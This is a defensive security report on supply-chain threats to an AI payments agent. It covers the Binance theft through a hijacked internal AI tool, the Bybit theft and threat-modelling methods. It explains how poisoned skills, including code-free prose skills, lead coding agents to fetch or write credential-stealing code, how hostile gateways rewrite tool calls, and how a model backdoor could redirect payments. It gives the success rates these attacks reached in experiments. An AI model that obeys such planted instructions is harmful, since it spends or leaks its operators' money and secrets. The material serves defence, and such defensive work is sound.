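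Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours of the theft, reports no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The thieves didn't need a key, because a signing service holds the keys on behalf of other programs and signs what a trusted program sends. An intruder who can start a trusted program can therefore spend the money. Keeping the payments agent's bank credential on a separate machine has the same limit, since such an intruder could still make payments without seeing the credential.

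No published account mentions a person approving the withdrawals. Hot wallets normally pay out without human approval because they have to serve customers at any hour, and the payments agent does the same for amounts below €10,000. But Binance lists "an advanced transaction-authorisation method" among the attackers' techniques, without explaining it, so the signing service may have had a further check that the thieves found a way to pass.

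The FBI attributed this theft to TraderTraitor as well. North Korea denied it.

### The hijacked AI tool

Binance has not disclosed which AI tool it was, which model it ran on or what permissions it had. Its only publicly known role in the attack was on 20 October, when the intruders used it to help reach two colleagues' computers. Muncaster reports that Binance afterwards rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests but does not prove that the tool could do more on staff computers than it should have.

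What other companies should learn from the case depends on the missing detail. The tool may simply have been allowed to run commands on employees' machines. In that case, ordinary remote-support software would have served the intruders just as well, and the remedy is to cut the tool's permissions. Or the intruders may have planted text that the tool's model processed as instructions while the tool was working for the two colleagues. That would be prompt injection from inside the company, and narrower permissions would reduce the damage but not remove the cause.

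Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the tool was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the poisoned package manager, the fake recruiter and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and concludes that "None of it required a model". In his view, security experts have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI, and hardly any time asking what they can do with the AI their victims already run.

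Nobody seems to have answered him directly. A week earlier, though, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had emphasized that AI helps the attackers. Ingham (2026) reports his remarks, made at the Oxford Union, in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*. The two positions are compatible, because thieves can use a model for work they could do without one. Landymore wonders whether AI produced the personal photos and videos that the false interviewer used to win the engineer's trust, but notes that Binance's report leaves this unclear.

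The Bybit case supports Segal on the older steps. There too, a developer ran a stranger's project on a work computer and the intruders used that developer's access to get further. No AI tool was involved. Segal's claim that Binance is the first large incident to raise the question of victims' own AI tools can hold only if two earlier incidents don't count as large. In July 2025, the intruder at Amazon Q tried to turn its users' coding assistant against them. A month later, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, prompted AI assistants on developers' computers to search for secrets.

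Segal advises running unvetted code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He thinks this would stop the whole attack. It would probably have contained the coding test, and perhaps the false simulator at Safe, but not the tampered Homebrew, which the engineer had no reason to treat as unvetted. Muncaster quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who wants firmer controls on what employees can download and run at work, but admits that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without interfering with their work.

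Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects an interview was fake has to admit to job hunting to report it, though he does not claim that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. This costs no money and might have helped a good deal here, because at least four weeks passed between the coding test and the theft.

### Whether Binance suffered a supply-chain attack

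The Bybit theft clearly meets ENISA's definition of a supply-chain attack, which requires an attack on a supplier that is then used to attack a target. The attackers broke into Safe and used Safe's page to reach Bybit's money.

The main reason to put Binance in the same category is the tampered Homebrew. Workbrew's *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026) describes the theft as a combination of software supply-chain security and social engineering. Workbrew sells companies a managed way to install Homebrew packages, so it has an interest in that reading. Nothing published indicates that anyone broke into the Homebrew project. The engineer got a doctored copy through an advertisement, and ENISA does not count look-alikes of that kind as supply-chain attacks. Binance also dealt with the infection, so the thieves were left with knowledge of who did what on the wallet team. The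 coding test came from a fake employer, not a supplier.

The AI tool is harder to classify. On the published evidence, this was an intrusion through employees that then spread through trusted internal software. It resembles a small supply-chain attack because the intruders used the tool to reach the two wallet engineers, who presumably trusted and used it. But the intruders were already inside Binance and the tool belonged to Binance, so the attack did not come through an outside supplier. This classification would have to change if it turned out that Binance had bought the tool and the attackers had compromised it at its maker.

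Almost everything known about the Binance break-in comes from Binance itself. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that the company is withholding some technical details to keep others from using them to plan new attacks. It also reports that the investigation continues and that independent reviewers will examine the findings. For Bybit, investigators for the exchange and investigators for its supplier each published findings, and their findings agree.

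### The two thefts compared

| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A developer's computer at Safe, a supplier | An engineer's computer at Binance |
| Trusted component | Safe's web page | The internal AI tool, then a container that the signing service accepted |
| Approval step | Three people signed a transaction that the page had misrepresented | No human approval reported |
| From break-in to theft | 17 days | Four to eight weeks |
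| Discovery of the theft | About half an hour afterwards | The same evening, exact time unpublished |
| Funds frozen | 3.84% after two months | About 45% after five days |

Quick discovery did not save much money in either case. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last of the three signers, and half an hour after he signed, a colleague phoned to tell him that the ether was gone. That one transaction had given the thieves control of the entire wallet, so an alarm after one minute would probably have come too late as well. An early alarm was more useful at Binance, because the thieves had to empty many wallets. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer, while the company was trying to freeze withdrawals, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the amount is in Singapore dollars).

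The Bybit thieves turned much of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. By April 2025 Zhou estimated that more than a quarter of the money could no longer be traced. Binance worked with partners on the affected blockchains and put the frozen amount at about $3 billion on the first night. Constantin puts the amount frozen or intercepted by 3 November at $2.85 billion, though frozen money has not necessarily been returned to its owner.

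Both exchanges covered their losses mostly without recovering the stolen money. Bybit refilled its ether reserves within about three days, largely through loans and purchases. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. Less than half of the stolen money had been frozen by then, so most of the replacement must have come from elsewhere. Binance had promised to pay from its emergency fund and its own money.

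### The payments agent's approval screen

Suppose the payments company's staff approve payments above €10,000 on a web page that a small software firm supplies. An attacker takes over the computer of a developer at that firm and changes one file in the firm's cloud storage. The new code acts only when the payments company's account is logged in and the payment is above €50,000.

A genuine invoice for €60,000 arrives. The model reads it correctly, the gateway passes on the tool call unchanged, and the agent's program sends the payment to the page for approval. The approver sees the right supplier and amount, and the account ending in 4417. When she clicks the button, the page returns an approved order to pay €60,000 into the account ending in 9062. The program confirms that an authorised person approved the order and sends it to the bank.

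The usual precautions fail here for the same reason that three signatures failed at Bybit. A second approver would see the same page. If an approver phoned the supplier on a known number and read out the account, the supplier would confirm it, because the page shows the correct account, 4417. Signed tool calls would not expose the change either, because it happens after the program has received the model's answer.

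If the page returned only the payment's number and a yes or no, and the program took the account from its own records, altered code on the page could not redirect the money. The code could still return a yes for a payment that the page never displayed, but the attacker would also need to get a false payment into the queue. A forged invoice might be enough to do that.

The theft could go unnoticed for much longer than the one at Bybit, where an empty wallet was hard to miss. The next bank statement would list a payment of €60,000 with the expected invoice number. If the agent matches statements to invoices by amount and invoice number, it will mark the invoice as paid, and the company may learn of the theft only when the supplier asks for its money. By then the bank has little chance of recalling the payment, particularly if it was an instant transfer, which arrives within seconds.

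An independent channel would be the bank's own app on the approver's phone, showing the payee's account and the amount from the order the bank received. She would see 4417 on the page and 9062 on the phone, and could stop the payment. This works because the page still shows the true account. If a dishonest gateway had changed the number before the payment reached the page, both screens would show 9062, and she would catch the change only by checking the number against a record of the supplier's details that neither the agent nor the gateway can change.

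## Threat-modelling an agent's dependencies

The payments company could have foreseen a theft through its approval page, even without knowing about Bybit, by listing everything the agent relies on and working out how an attacker could use each part. This is threat modelling, a systematic search for what could go wrong in a system. The system's owner does it before an attack to decide which protections to build first. The usual steps are to draw how data moves, mark the trust boundaries, list what an attacker would want and go through the possible attacks on each part.

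### Data flows and trust boundaries

A supplier emails a PDF invoice, which the company stores on its cloud platform. The agent reads the file and sends the text through the gateway to the model provider, and the model's tool calls come back by the same route. The agent queries the supplier database and sends a payment order to the bank. Orders above €10,000 go to the approval page first. The agent requests temporary credentials from the cloud platform to open files and read secrets.

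Another flow takes place before the agent starts. A build machine downloads libraries from PyPI, packs them into a container with the agent's own code and uploads the container to the cloud platform. A diagram of the running agent omits this flow and every tool on the build machine.

A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parties that trust each other to different degrees. An invoice crosses one when it arrives, because anybody can send an invoice. A library crosses one when the build machine downloads it. Other boundaries separate the agent from the gateway, the gateway from the provider, and the agent from the cloud platform, the approval page and the bank.

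There is also no boundary between an installed library and the €10,000 check, for example. If the bank enforced that limit instead, hostile code in the agent could not reach it.

The obvious assets are the money in the company's account and the agent's four credentials. An attacker could also use the suppliers' bank details and invoices for fraud. The company needs to be able to pay on time, and if a payment goes wrong, it needs logs that show who did what.

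### STRIDE

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. The analyst goes through all six for each part of the diagram. For the payments agent's main dependencies, this gives:

| Threat | Library | Gateway | Model provider | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A thief publishes a release in the maintainers' name | A false server answers at the gateway's address | A cheaper model answers under another model's name | An intruder poses as the agent |
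| Tampering: changing data or code | Hostile code removes the €10,000 check | The operator changes an account number in a tool call | Poisoned training text plants a backdoor | An intruder replaces the agent's container |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | Hostile code deletes the agent's log | The operator denies changing an answer | The provider has no record of its answer | The platform has no record of who opened a secret |
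| Information disclosure: leaking data | Hostile code copies credentials | The operator reads invoices | A thief copies stored prompts | A default identity opens unrelated files |
| Denial of service: stopping the system | Malware crashes the agent | The gateway stops forwarding requests | The provider suspends the account | A cloud region fails |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | A library for reading PDFs orders payments | An ordinary user becomes an administrator | A false tool call queries the supplier database | An outsider becomes an administrator |

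By filling in the repudiation row, the company would have learned in advance that it could not prove whether its gateway or its provider produced a wrong account number. The row is easy to skip because no money is lost at the moment of repudiation.

STRIDE does not rank threats, and one attack often belongs in several rows. Its main weakness is that analysts apply it only to the parts they have drawn on the diagram. LiteLLM's release pipeline included the Trivy scanner, which probably leaked LiteLLM's publishing credential in March. If an analyst at LiteLLM had drawn the pipeline and considered "information disclosure" for the scanner, the next step would have been to list the more than 230 secrets the scanning job could access.

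### An attack tree for a misdirected payment

Unlike STRIDE, which starts from the parts of a system, an attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. The goal is at the top, and the different ways to reach it branch off below. Any one branch is enough to reach the goal, provided all the conditions on that branch hold.

- Money reaches the wrong account
  - Library: the build installs a malicious version, and its code either changes the payee or steals a bank credential that works elsewhere
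  - Gateway: an attacker controls the gateway and changes the account number, and the agent's program accepts the number in the tool call
  - Model: the model has a backdoor, an invoice contains the trigger, and the agent's program accepts the number in the tool call
  - Provider's stored data: a thief reads about a coming payment and writes to announce new bank details, and staff believe the letter
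  - Cloud platform: an intruder becomes an administrator, and the bank credential is in the company's cloud account
  - Approval page: an attacker changes the supplier's code, and the agent's program takes the account number from the page

The tree makes it easier to see which measure would block the most branches. The gateway and model branches share a condition, so a program that took account numbers only from the company's own supplier records would block both, but it would not stop an attacker with a stolen bank credential. If the bank refused to pay any account outside an agreed list, it would block every branch except the fraudulent letter, provided that the stolen credential could not change the list and the attacker had no account on it. The letter would still work because the staff would add the new account themselves.

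Each condition can have its own tree. For the build to install a malicious library, somebody must publish one. That may require a stolen publishing credential, which a tool in the publisher's pipeline, such as the scanner, may have leaked. The scanner is therefore in the payments company's tree too, three levels below "library". An analyst might trace one library that far, but is unlikely to do so for 200.

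### What the catalogues add and miss

Several organisations publish catalogues of threats to AI systems, which can suggest ones an analyst has missed. One test of these catalogues is whether they would have led an analyst at LiteLLM to identify the scanner as a risk before March 2026.

ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems. FINOS's *Model Tampering* links its description of altered models to the ATLAS entry called AI Supply Chain Compromise. That entry is a useful reminder to consider where training data, models and AI software come from. But Trivy is a general-purpose scanner, so an analyst looking for AI components would probably have missed it. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, fits Trivy better because it has an entry on compromised software dependencies and development tools.

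OWASP, a non-profit community that works on software security, published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) with input from more than 100 security specialists. The public draft of the list's supply-chain entry, *Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, covers parts that an ordinary software inventory would omit, such as instructions that an agent loads from a remote store and the descriptions attached to its tools. Snyk's course on the same category, *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, also includes registries and update channels.

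The draft recommends pinned dependencies, signed components and an inventory of everything the agent uses while it runs. The scanner Trivy never runs in the agent, so a company could have completed that inventory without listing it. The draft's example of the attack on Nx, a software build tool, might have helped more. Intruders exploited a weak automated workflow on GitHub to publish a malicious release of Nx. An analyst who then examined LiteLLM's own workflows for similar weaknesses would have quickly found the unpinned scanner.

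MAESTRO, a method that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers and has the analyst look for threats within and between them. The layers include agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, and security and compliance, which spans all the others. A security scanner such as Trivy clearly belongs in that last layer, but MAESTRO's examples there mostly concern AI programs that do security work, so the layer would have led an analyst to Trivy only if they read it broadly.

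FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, writes for the kind of company that might run a payments agent. Its entry *Model supply-chain tampering* covers training data, weights, GPU firmware, cloud systems and machine-learning libraries in the provider's pipeline. The controls it links to include contracts with providers and limits on who can open model files. The entry gives a company good questions to ask a model provider and covers hardware more fully than the other catalogues, but it would not have led the company to the scanner. A longer version, *Tampering With the Foundational Model*, leaves the risks of ordinary open-source software to established security frameworks. FINOS published the third version of its *AI Governance Framework* (2026) on 26 October, five days after LiteLLM's second malicious release.

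That division of labour is reasonable as long as someone does the other half. If a bank's AI team uses an AI catalogue and its software team considers the agent the AI team's responsibility, the build machine may go unexamined. Using several AI catalogues might not close the gap, because they overlap and refer to one another. For example, OWASP (2026) links its newer list for language-model applications to ATLAS and to its own list for agents.

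Chu argues that most classifications don't tell a designer where to put a control because they sort threats by type of attack, and proposes sorting them by seven architectural layers instead. Chu also argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, but this is too strong as a working rule for the payments agent. If a backdoor in the model made the agent use the wrong account number, checking the tool call against supplier records would still catch the error.

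### Dependencies chosen at run time

An analyst can list the dependencies discussed so far before the agent starts, but many agents also load new ones while they work, such as skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular task. A tool server is a program or online service that provides tools to agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of describing and calling tools. The agent or its user may find either in a public marketplace and start using it within seconds.

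*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books business travel. It searches for hotels near a conference, reads a blog that mentions a corporate discount, and downloads a Python library that the blog recommends. Nobody could have reviewed that library before the agent started, because nobody knew the agent would choose it.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and registered a look-alike web address. By 5 July 2026, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. The skills were still harmless at that point, so they could gain installations and rise in the rankings.

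On 11 July the attacker added a set-up document to the skills, with instructions for the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On a Mac or a Unix computer, the program searched 127 places for credentials. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the set-up document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. A person who read only the main file before installing the skill would have found nothing wrong.

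The marketplace recorded more than 1.7 million installations. Far fewer people were affected, because the total covers several skills and can count the same user many times. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and users still have to delete installed copies themselves.

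The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious, so a three-day waiting period would have ended 19 days before they came down.

A tool server can be just as harmful. The OWASP draft lists a server on npm that posed as a connector to the email service Postmark and secretly sent the attacker a copy of each email. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes another case, in which hidden commands in a tool's description made an assistant leak private data.

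### Two experiments with poisoned skills

A skill can make a coding agent run malicious code without instructing it to. Skills contain examples that show how to do a task, and coding agents tend to copy these into their own programs and run them. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in such examples. They wrote 81 malicious skills, used a model to expand them to 1,070, and tested all of these on eight combinations of agent and model.

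The agents wrote or ran the malicious code in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, depending on the combination of agent software and model, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. With Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best-defended combination that ran the code, plain instructions to do something harmful never worked, but hidden examples worked 2.3% of the time. The software around the model also mattered. GLM-4.7 ran the code in 2.4% of tests in Claude Code but in 27.1% in OpenHands, which had no comparable protections. For two combinations, more than 60% of tests failed for technical reasons, so their true rates are probably higher than published.

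Only one malicious skill succeeded with all three models tested in Claude Code. Its nine lines changed pip's settings so that pip would also fetch packages from the attacker's server. Because the changed settings persist, a skill that an agent uses briefly can compromise libraries that the same computer installs months later.

Automatic scanning of the skill files caught 90.7% of these attacks, and only 2.5% got past both the scan and the model's own caution. That result depends on the skill containing code for a scanner to find. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents skills that contain no code. They describe the harmful action in ordinary prose, as a company rule, and the agent writes the malicious program itself. For example, a skill might require the agent to report the "ambient" properties of its computer to a monitoring office,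 and spell out the attacker's address in words.

Across three agents and three models, the attack stole all the targeted secrets in up to 77.67% of tests and ran the attacker's code in up to 67.33%. Two scanners detected none of the original skills, but the researchers wrote only twelve, so the 0% detection rate is a rough figure. After an automatic process rewrote the skills to work more often, the scanners detected at most a third of them.

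They also conclude that better-aligned models are easier to deceive because such models follow rules more faithfully. Their results give this little support. On average, GPT-5.4 mini leaked secrets most often but ran the attacker's code least often, and three models are too few to establish the claim.

Both experiments began after the agent had loaded the skill, so neither measures how often an agent would choose a malicious skill. Both used coding agents, which can run almost any command. The payments agent's tools only query suppliers and release payments, so a skill could not make it write and run a program. But a skill for reading Bulgarian invoices could contain a "rule" that payments for port fees go to the account ending in 9062.

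### Why a bill of materials misses them

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and usually a hash of each. Microsoft's *Secure the software supply chain* recommends SBOMs for identifying a product's licences and known flaws. After the LiteLLM attack on 24 March, a company with an SBOM for each of its programs could have searched them in minutes for the compromised versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, even if LiteLLM had been installed only as a dependency of another package.

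Developers normally produce the SBOM when they build the software, so it cannot include a skill that the agent picks later. Yang and colleagues call such dependencies "non-enumerable", meaning that nobody can list them all in advance. The SBOM also has no hash for a tool server that runs on somebody else's computer, and the server's operator can change the code or the tool descriptions at any time without the customer installing anything.

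Coding agents often install libraries and rewrite lock files as they work, which can make even the ordinary part of the list outdated. Build tools are missing because an SBOM describes the finished product, so an SBOM for LiteLLM would not include Trivy, which was used in its build process.

The natural fix is to record dependencies as the agent loads them. The agent's software could compute and log the hash of each skill and refuse any unapproved skill. Chu has published a bill-of-materials format for agents, and the OWASP draft recommends checking signatures and hashes again while the agent runs. A hash would have revealed that the Paperclip skills had changed on 11 July, but not whether the original was safe. It also would not reveal changes on a remote tool server. For the payments company, it would be easier to give its agent no way to load skills or connect to new servers.

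### The chance that one package turns bad

Each library on its own is very unlikely to turn malicious in a given year, which makes it tempting to stop worrying about any of them. Let p be the probability that, within a year, an attacker compromises a particular package and the company installs the malicious version. The package causes no harm with probability 1 − p. If the packages are independent, all n of them cause no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

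1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 200 packages and an illustrative p of 0.05%, the chance of no compromise in a year is 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the company has a 9.5% chance of at least one. Over five years, that chance rises to 39%. Removing half the packages would cut the yearly chance to 4.9%.

The result depends heavily on what p includes. Suppose 0.05% is only the chance that somebody publishes a malicious version. If the company builds its software once a day and has the same 11.5% chance of downloading that version as it had in March, the yearly risk falls to about 1.1%.

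The assumption that packages are compromised independently is the weaker one. Suppose ten maintainers each publish 20 of the 200 packages, and an attacker who steals a maintainer's credential compromises all 20 together. Each package still has a yearly risk of 0.05%, but there are now only ten credentials to steal, so the chance of at least one compromise falls to about 0.5%. Each compromise, however, affects 20 packages instead of one. The average number of compromised packages per year is still 0.1, so a company that looked only at the 0.5% would greatly underestimate its risk.

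A shared build tool can also add a risk that the estimate of p left out. If most of the 200 projects use the same scanner, and there is a 2% chance a year (also an illustrative figure) that attackers use it to reach at least one of them, the total risk rises from 9.5% to 1 − 0.98 × 0.905, or 11.3%. Counting the 200 packages more carefully would not reveal the scanner, because it is not one of them.

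The risk also changes once an attack is under way. On 23 March, four days after attackers had turned Trivy into a tool for stealing credentials, LiteLLM's chance of being compromised the next day was far higher than the daily average. Attackers also prefer some targets to others. If every package had a constant yearly risk of 0.05% and compromises were independent, a given package's chance of two in one year would be about one in eight million, but LiteLLM had two in seven months. Choosing LiteLLM because attackers hit it twice biases this comparison, but under these assumptions such a repeat would be unlikely even among the several hundred thousand packages on PyPI.

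The formula is still a good reason to remove libraries the agent doesn't need. But when deciding what to inspect, the company would do better to look for the build tools and accounts that could compromise many of its packages at once.

### Seven cases compared

In three of the following cases, a diagram of the running payments agent would not have shown how the attackers got in. It would have included LiteLLM as a library, but not the scanner, the forgotten master key, or Mixpanel, which received no data from agents. The last column names the control to put in place first and who would have had to do it.

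| Case | Layer | Route | Warning signs | First control that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Library | Stolen publishing credential, probably through Trivy | No matching release in the public source code | Customer: a lock file with hashes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Library and gateway | Leaked master key, then the official release pipeline | New workflows, and release protections switched off | LiteLLM: revoke the key and test that it no longer works |
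| Hostile gateways, 2026 | Gateway | Operator changes the model's tool calls | Tool calls nobody requested, or unfamiliar payees | Customer: connect directly to the provider |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Model provider's supplier | Fraudulent text message, then export of a dataset | None visible to customers before OpenAI's notice | OpenAI: give Mixpanel no names or email addresses |
| Entra ID flaw, July 2025 (no known victims) | Cloud platform | Token from one tenant accepted in another | An administrator's login name beside a Microsoft service's name, but only after changes | Microsoft: check that both tokens belong to the same tenant |
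| Bybit, February 2025 | Approval page | Altered file in Safe's cloud storage | A hash on the signing device that did not match the intended transfer | Bybit: compute the hash on a separate computer |
| Binance, October 2026 | Staff computers and internal tools | False job interview, then an internal AI tool and a deployment token | Malware on a wallet engineer's computer in June | Binance: run strangers' code only in a disposable virtual machine |

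## Limiting what a compromised dependency can do

LiteLLM published malicious code again in October 2026, although it had rebuilt its release pipeline after March. The payments company cannot prevent such attacks on its suppliers. Lock files, waiting periods and provenance checks make it less likely to install a malicious release, but it should also assume that some dependency will eventually be compromised and design the agent to limit how much money and data the attacker can then take.

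### Moving the bank credential and the limit out of the agent

In the original design, the agent's process contains both the bank payment credential and the code that compares each amount with €10,000. Python lets any library replace functions in the running program, so one line in a hostile library can swap the comparison for a function that approves everything. The library can also skip the comparison and send its own order to the bank, which accepts it because the credential is valid.

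Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* advises against relying on security rules in an agent's standing instructions, because models do not always follow them. It describes cutting the agent's permissions and tools to the minimum as the only protection that works every time. For the payments agent, permissions matter more than tools. If the company removed the payment tool from the list it sends to the model, the model could no longer order payments, but hostile code in the agent's process could still use the bank credential.

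The company therefore moves both the credential and the limit into a separate payment service. If it moved only the credential, the service would make any payment the agent requested, much as Binance's signing service signed whatever a trusted program sent. Moving only the limit would leave the credential with the agent, where a thief could take it and make payments without going through the service.

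The payment service is a small program without a language model. It runs in its own cloud account, and the company builds it on a separate machine. The agent sends it a supplier number, an amount and an invoice number, but no account number. The service then applies four rules:

- It takes the account number from a list of approved payees, which the agent cannot change, and rejects any supplier that is not on the list.
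- It releases payments of up to €10,000 on its own and holds larger ones for a person.
- It releases at most €50,000 on its own in any 24 hours and holds the rest for a person.
- It pays each supplier's invoice number only once.

The service needs few libraries. If each package has a 0.05% chance of being compromised in a year, an illustrative figure, an agent with 200 packages has a 9.5% chance of at least one compromise that year, while a service with five has a chance of about 0.25%. Much of that advantage would disappear if the agent and the service were built on the same machine, using the same vulnerable scanner.

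*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, supports this separation. It recommends giving roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" to different components with clear boundaries between them. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the payments company's, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity.

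The new design slows some legitimate payments. Staff have to add each new supplier before the agent can pay it, and at the end of a busy month, small invoices may total more than €50,000 in a day and have to wait for approval.

### The largest loss before and after

Suppose the company's account holds €2 million.

| What the attacker controls | Largest loss before | Largest loss after |
|---|---|---|
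| A library in the agent | €2,000,000 in one order | €50,000 in 24 hours, only to approved payees |
| The gateway or the model | €2,000,000 in 200 orders of €10,000 | €50,000 in 24 hours, only to approved payees |
| The payment service | No such service | €2,000,000 |

The total also depends on how quickly somebody notices. An attacker who goes unnoticed for T hours can move at most

€50,000 × (⌊T/24⌋ + 1)

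where the half-brackets mean rounding down. From 18:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday is 63 hours, which allows €150,000. If the cap started afresh each midnight, the attacker could use it on all four calendar days and move €200,000.

The attacker receives none of this money directly unless they control an account on the list, as a dishonest supplier would. But even an outsider can profit from a false payment to an honest supplier by writing to that supplier in the company's name and asking for the overpayment to be refunded to the account ending in 9062. The service could prevent most false payments by checking every payment against purchase orders that staff enter in a system the agent cannot change. This works for goods that the company orders in advance, but not for an electricity bill.

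An attacker can still get their account onto the list by sending a letter that claims a supplier has new bank details. The company can require two people for any change to the list, have one of them phone the supplier on a known number, and wait a day before the service uses the new account.

The payment service is now the best target, because whoever controls it can ignore all four rules. The company should therefore have the bank also enforce the payee list and a daily limit, if the bank offers this, so that a hostile payment service is still subject to limits outside its own code.

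The agent still has other credentials and a great deal of data that could be exposed. There is little evidence for the controls that protect them, and it comes more from incidents than from experiments. The agencies' guidance presents these controls as good practice but gives no measured success rates. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list incident response and the containment of tool calls among the open research problems, and warn that separate defences rarely combine well.

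### Short-lived credentials from a broker

A credential broker stores permanent secrets and issues temporary credentials. For example, an agent requests access to a supplier database using the identity that the cloud platform gives its container. The broker checks its rules and returns a credential that allows the agent to read supplier names and unpaid invoices for 15 minutes. A thief who copies the credential can read those records until it expires but cannot change anything in the database.

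Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that lacked such limits. Malware in the gateway searched the process's environment variables for terms such as "token" and "password", found the login details for the gateway's database, and used them to copy the records that hold keys to model providers. Microsoft recommends keeping those keys in a managed secret store and giving each team its own virtual key, which works only at the gateway and has a spending limit.

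A broker does not stop code already inside the agent, because that code can request credentials as the agent. Cornelißen reports that the malware in October's LiteLLM release similarly requested the machine's role credentials from the cloud platform. Its backdoor also ran the stealer again every hour, so the thief would always have had a valid credential if each lasted an hour, but only about a quarter of the time if each lasted 15 minutes.

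Short credential lifetimes help most when thieves are slow to use what they steal. Martin reports that the October attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, by which time many 15-minute credentials would have expired. But that time is measured from the upload, not from each theft, and a thief could automate the tests to run within seconds of stealing a credential.

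The database should also check permissions at each request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a system which checks them only at start-up may go on allowing actions based on an outdated decision. The broker is another service for the company to maintain. The agent stops if the broker fails, and an intruder who takes over the broker puts every secret in it at risk.

### A list of permitted outbound addresses

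A firewall lets the agent connect only to the gateway, the database, the company's file store, the broker, the payment service and the log service. It runs outside the agent's container, so hostile code in the agent cannot edit the firewall's rules.

Allowing outbound connections only to a list of permitted addresses would have blocked the main route for sending out stolen data in both LiteLLM attacks. After the March attack, Trend Micro advised companies to block models.litellm.cloud, where the malware sent its data, and a second address, checkmarx.zone. Blocking specific addresses helps only after somebody has published them, whereas a list of permitted addresses also blocks unknown ones.

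Microsoft's case shows why the rule belongs in the network. The malware tried to send data with Python's web library, then with the program curl, then with wget. If a rule had restricted only one, the malware could still have used the other two, but a firewall drops all three connections if the destination is not on the list.

Attackers can still misuse a permitted destination. If the rule allows the cloud provider's entire file storage service, malware can upload the supplier list to space the attacker rents there, so the rule has to name the company's own storage. Malware can also hide data in the domain names it looks up. The company's own DNS server may forward these lookups to the attacker's server, so the data can get out without a direct connection from the agent.

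Build machines are harder to restrict because they need to download libraries. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, recommends a private mirror that serves only vetted versions. Build machines then need to connect only to the mirror. But somebody has to vet every update, which a small company may find more work than the firewall.

Fu et al. and Liu et al. tested allowlists on coding agents that received malicious tool calls from a gateway, with mixed results. Neither team tested credential-stealing malware in a library, so their figures are weak evidence about cases like LiteLLM's, where an allowlist should work better.

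### Keeping account data away from the model

The model can read an invoice without the account number. A separate program can replace each account number with a label before the agent receives the text, so the model gets "pay €9,400 to ACCOUNT_1". European account numbers, called IBANs, are easy to find because they contain two check digits. The program converts the IBAN to a single number and divides it by 97, and a valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Only about one in 97 random strings with the right format passes this test.

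Before replacing the number, the program can compare it with the one in the approved list and hold the invoice if they differ. This is better than having the model compare them, because a gateway cannot alter the program's result.

The program also removes old transactions from bank statements, so an intruder in the gateway, the provider or the agent itself can steal much less. The program has to run in a separate process from the agent, because a hostile library in the same process could read the original text first.

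The program is weakest on scanned invoices because it has to turn the picture into text before it can remove anything. If it misreads one digit, an account number may fail the IBAN test and stay in the text. The program may also miss a sentence that gives only the last four digits.

Masking account numbers does not prevent the fraudulent letter about new bank details, because the model normally still receives the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the invoice number. The program could also replace names and invoice numbers with labels, but the company would then have to test whether the model still reads invoices correctly.

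### Approval on a separate device

The approver confirms any payment above €10,000 on her phone, without using the web page that showed her the invoice. The payment service sends the supplier's name, the account number and the amount to the phone. If she agrees, the phone signs exactly those details with a key that never leaves it, and the service releases the payment only if the signature matches the order. An approval for €60,000 to the account ending in 4417 therefore cannot release money to the one ending in 9062.

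The company should use the bank's own app for this where it can, because the approval then also protects against a compromised payment service.

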